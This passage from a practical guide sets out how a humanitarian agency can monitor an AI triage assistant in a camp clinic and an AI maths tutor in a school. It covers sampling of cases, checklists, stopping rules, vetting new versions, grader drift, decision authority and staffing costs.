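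Suppose that between months 1 and 3 the average score rises from 9.0 to 10.5 in classes A and B, which have the tutor, and from 9.4 to 10.3 in the others. The classes with the tutor gained 0.6 questions more, or 0.15 SD if the standard deviation is four questions. But after the same correction for similarity among pupils as in Rori's schools in Ghana, the margin of error is roughly ±0.56 SD, though allowing for starting scores would narrow it. Results from one school could therefore reveal serious harm to learning, but not a gain of the size found in Sierra Leone. Ten schools using the same quizzes and schedule could pool their results and reduce the margin to about ±0.18 SD.

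After month 5 no class is waiting, and the school can swap topics between classes instead.

Each month a translator prepares 30 of the students' conversations with the AI tutor for the mathematics teacher to review, 15 drawn at random and 15 on the topic with the worst quiz results. The random 15 have a 79% chance of including a fault that occurs in one conversation in ten, but only a 14% chance if it occurs in one in a hundred. A translator who knows mathematics may correct an error without noticing, so the instructions should tell her to leave mistakes in and mark unclear passages.

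**A facilitator's checklist.** Once a week each facilitator spends ten minutes answering questions that require no mathematics:

- How many pupils on the list were present, and how many tablets worked?
- Did the tutor reply in a language that the pupils understood?
- Did it give an answer before the pupil had tried?
- When two pairs typed the same question, did they get the same final answer?
- Did the tutor's answer to this week's test question match the one on the card?

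The last two can alert someone to a mathematical error they would not recognise on their own. If two pairs get different answers to the same sum, at least one is wrong, and the facilitator can photograph both screens for the teacher. If the tutor gives every pair the same wrong answer, only the card will show the error.

### When to stop, and what to use instead

The agency should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a success to defend yet. No published study appears to have tested such rules in a camp, so the thresholds below are based on judgment.

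| What happens | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies or suffers serious harm, possibly because of the assistant's advice | Switch the assistant off for cases of that kind | Same day |
| The assistant treats a scripted life-threatening emergency as routine | Switch it off for cases of that kind | Same day |
| The clinician finds ten or more missed emergencies among the 150 warning-sign cases | Put the whole assistant in shadow mode | Two days |
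| Nobody competent has read any cases for a month | Put the whole assistant in shadow mode | End of the month |
| The tutor gives a wrong answer to a test question | Stop using it for that topic | Same day |
| Classes with the tutor gain less than the others two months running | Return to fixed lessons and ask the teacher to investigate | Next lesson |

Even when the assistant performs as usual, the clinician will find ten or more missed emergencies in about 5% of months, assuming the misses occur independently. A threshold of ten would therefore make the clinic stop the assistant needlessly about once in two years. If the number of missed emergencies doubled, the clinic would detect the increase within one month 62% of the time and within two months 86% of the time. With a threshold of eight, the clinic would detect the increase sooner but stop the assistant needlessly more often.

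Switching off the assistant protects patients only if its replacement is at least as good. The clinic's fallback is a printed card of danger signs, and health workers send anyone with one of these signs to the clinic that day. Suppose they send 1,500 people a month using the card, where the assistant flagged 1,000. The clinic would then see about 17 more people a day, which takes nearly three hours at ten minutes each, and it has to know in advance who will see them. It should also measure how many emergencies the card misses by running the assistant in shadow mode for a month before launch while health workers use the card. If the card alone misses 40 emergencies a month, switching off an assistant that misses 25 would do harm. The clinic should then keep the assistant on while somebody repairs it, and have health workers use the card as well.

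At the school, fixed lessons or paper exercises can replace the tutor at little risk, so the rule for pausing it can be stricter. With only six classes, the tutor could easily look worse for two months by chance, but an unnecessary pause would do pupils little harm.

### Before a new version goes live

A supplier can change the assistant without changing its name, so the clinic's contract should fix the version and require notice of any update. A records clerk can also enter 20 scripted messages every week, as a simple form of simulated patient, and report any sudden change in the results.

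Before accepting a new version, the agency tests the old and new versions on 100 scripted emergencies and 100 routine messages in the camp's languages. If the new version misses a life-threatening emergency that the old one caught, the agency rejects it. Otherwise the new version runs in shadow mode for two weeks, while both versions judge about 5,000 cases. If they disagree on 2%, the clinician can read those 100 cases in five hours and see which version is right more often. Those 100 will not include cases that both versions get wrong, so the usual sampling has to continue.

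Emergencies that the clinician discovers in daily use make good test cases. But once the supplier has used a case to fix the software, the agency should replace that case in the test, because passing it no longer shows that the software can handle new cases of that kind.

The clinic has to measure the gap between grader and clinician again whenever it changes the grader or the assistant. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that one model's medical answers scored 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 points higher on its hard questions when researchers used a different grader from OpenAI's, so no single correction would have fixed both scores. When the assistant changes, the same grader may judge the new version's style differently.

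When scores move and nobody has announced a change, either the assistant or the grader may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this problem. The clinic can check whether the grader has changed by having it score the same 100 old replies every month. If those scores move, the grader has changed.

### Who decides and who pays

One named person in the clinic, such as the senior clinical officer, can switch the assistant off without asking anyone. The head of the school has the same power over the tutor. Complaints from patients, pupils and parents go to these two people. Each needs a deputy in case an emergency happens on their day off.

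Switching a tool back on should be harder than switching it off. The agency's health or education coordinator makes the decision with the remote clinician or the mathematics teacher, and records the reasons. The supplier may explain what it has repaired, but it has no vote and does not choose which cases the experts read.

The agency sets aside the monitoring budget for the whole period of use, including the fallback. A project team that has to show high use of the tool should not control this money, because the team would have a reason to cut the checks first.

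| Task | Who does it | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Read 200 sampled cases and 15 from follow-up | Remote clinician | 11 |
| Reread 20 cases | Second clinician | 1 |
| Draw samples, match return visits, enter scripted messages | Records clerk | 10 |
| Phone 300 patients | Local caller | 25 |
| Visit 30 patients | Community health workers | 20 |
| Repeat six visits | Supervisor | 4 |
| Run the grader and check versions | Technician | 4 |
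| Write the quiz and read 30 chats | Mathematics teacher elsewhere | 5 |
| Translate 30 chats | Translator | 10 |
| Give and mark six quizzes | Facilitators | 9 |
| Fill in checklists | Facilitators | 4 |
| Trace pupils who missed the quiz | School clerk | 5 |
| Monthly meetings on the results | Five people, including the clinician and the teacher | 5 |
| Total | | 113 |

The plan takes about two thirds of a full-time job, split among many people. Experts are needed for only 19 of the 113 hours, including their time in meetings. The estimates assume three minutes per case, five per call and 40 per visit, and a camp with long distances or poor records would need more. Good warning signs can reduce the time reviewers spend reading records. Five signs halved that time in TriggerPrim, primary care software developed in Spain, according to pslhub's *Validation of a reduced set of high-performance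 triggers* (2023).

If the agency can afford only part of the plan, it should keep the clinician's readings, the weekly scripted messages and the paper quiz. It should cut the AI grader first, because the grader contributes the least here and its results can't be interpreted without the clinician's labels.

### Harms that would escape the plan

Many of the 20 patients whose emergencies the assistant misses each month will get help too late or not at all. The clinician reads only about five of those cases, often days later. Her review can protect future patients, but most of the 20 have no immediate safeguard except the danger-sign card and their own decision to come back.

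A rare error without a warning sign could continue for years. If the assistant misread an expression used by a few families from the same region, it might miss one emergency every few months, and the sample would probably never include any of those cases. The assistant, the grader and the two clinicians also cannot see a danger sign that the health worker did not notice or did not type in.

The plan also leaves out people who don't reach the assistant. A woman who once made a long trip because of a false alarm may not ask again, and then she won't be in any of the samples. Slow harms are also hard to detect. A week's follow-up can't show that a man's high blood pressure went untreated, and a monthly quiz doesn't measure whether a girl has lost the habit of trying a problem before she asks for help.

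Monitoring can harm patients. Callers, translators and health workers learn private things about their neighbours, and a phone call about a pregnancy can endanger a woman who has kept it secret. Callers should therefore give no details to anyone else who answers. The clinic should ask for consent at the first visit and leave out patients who refuse, even though they will then be among the people it knows least about.
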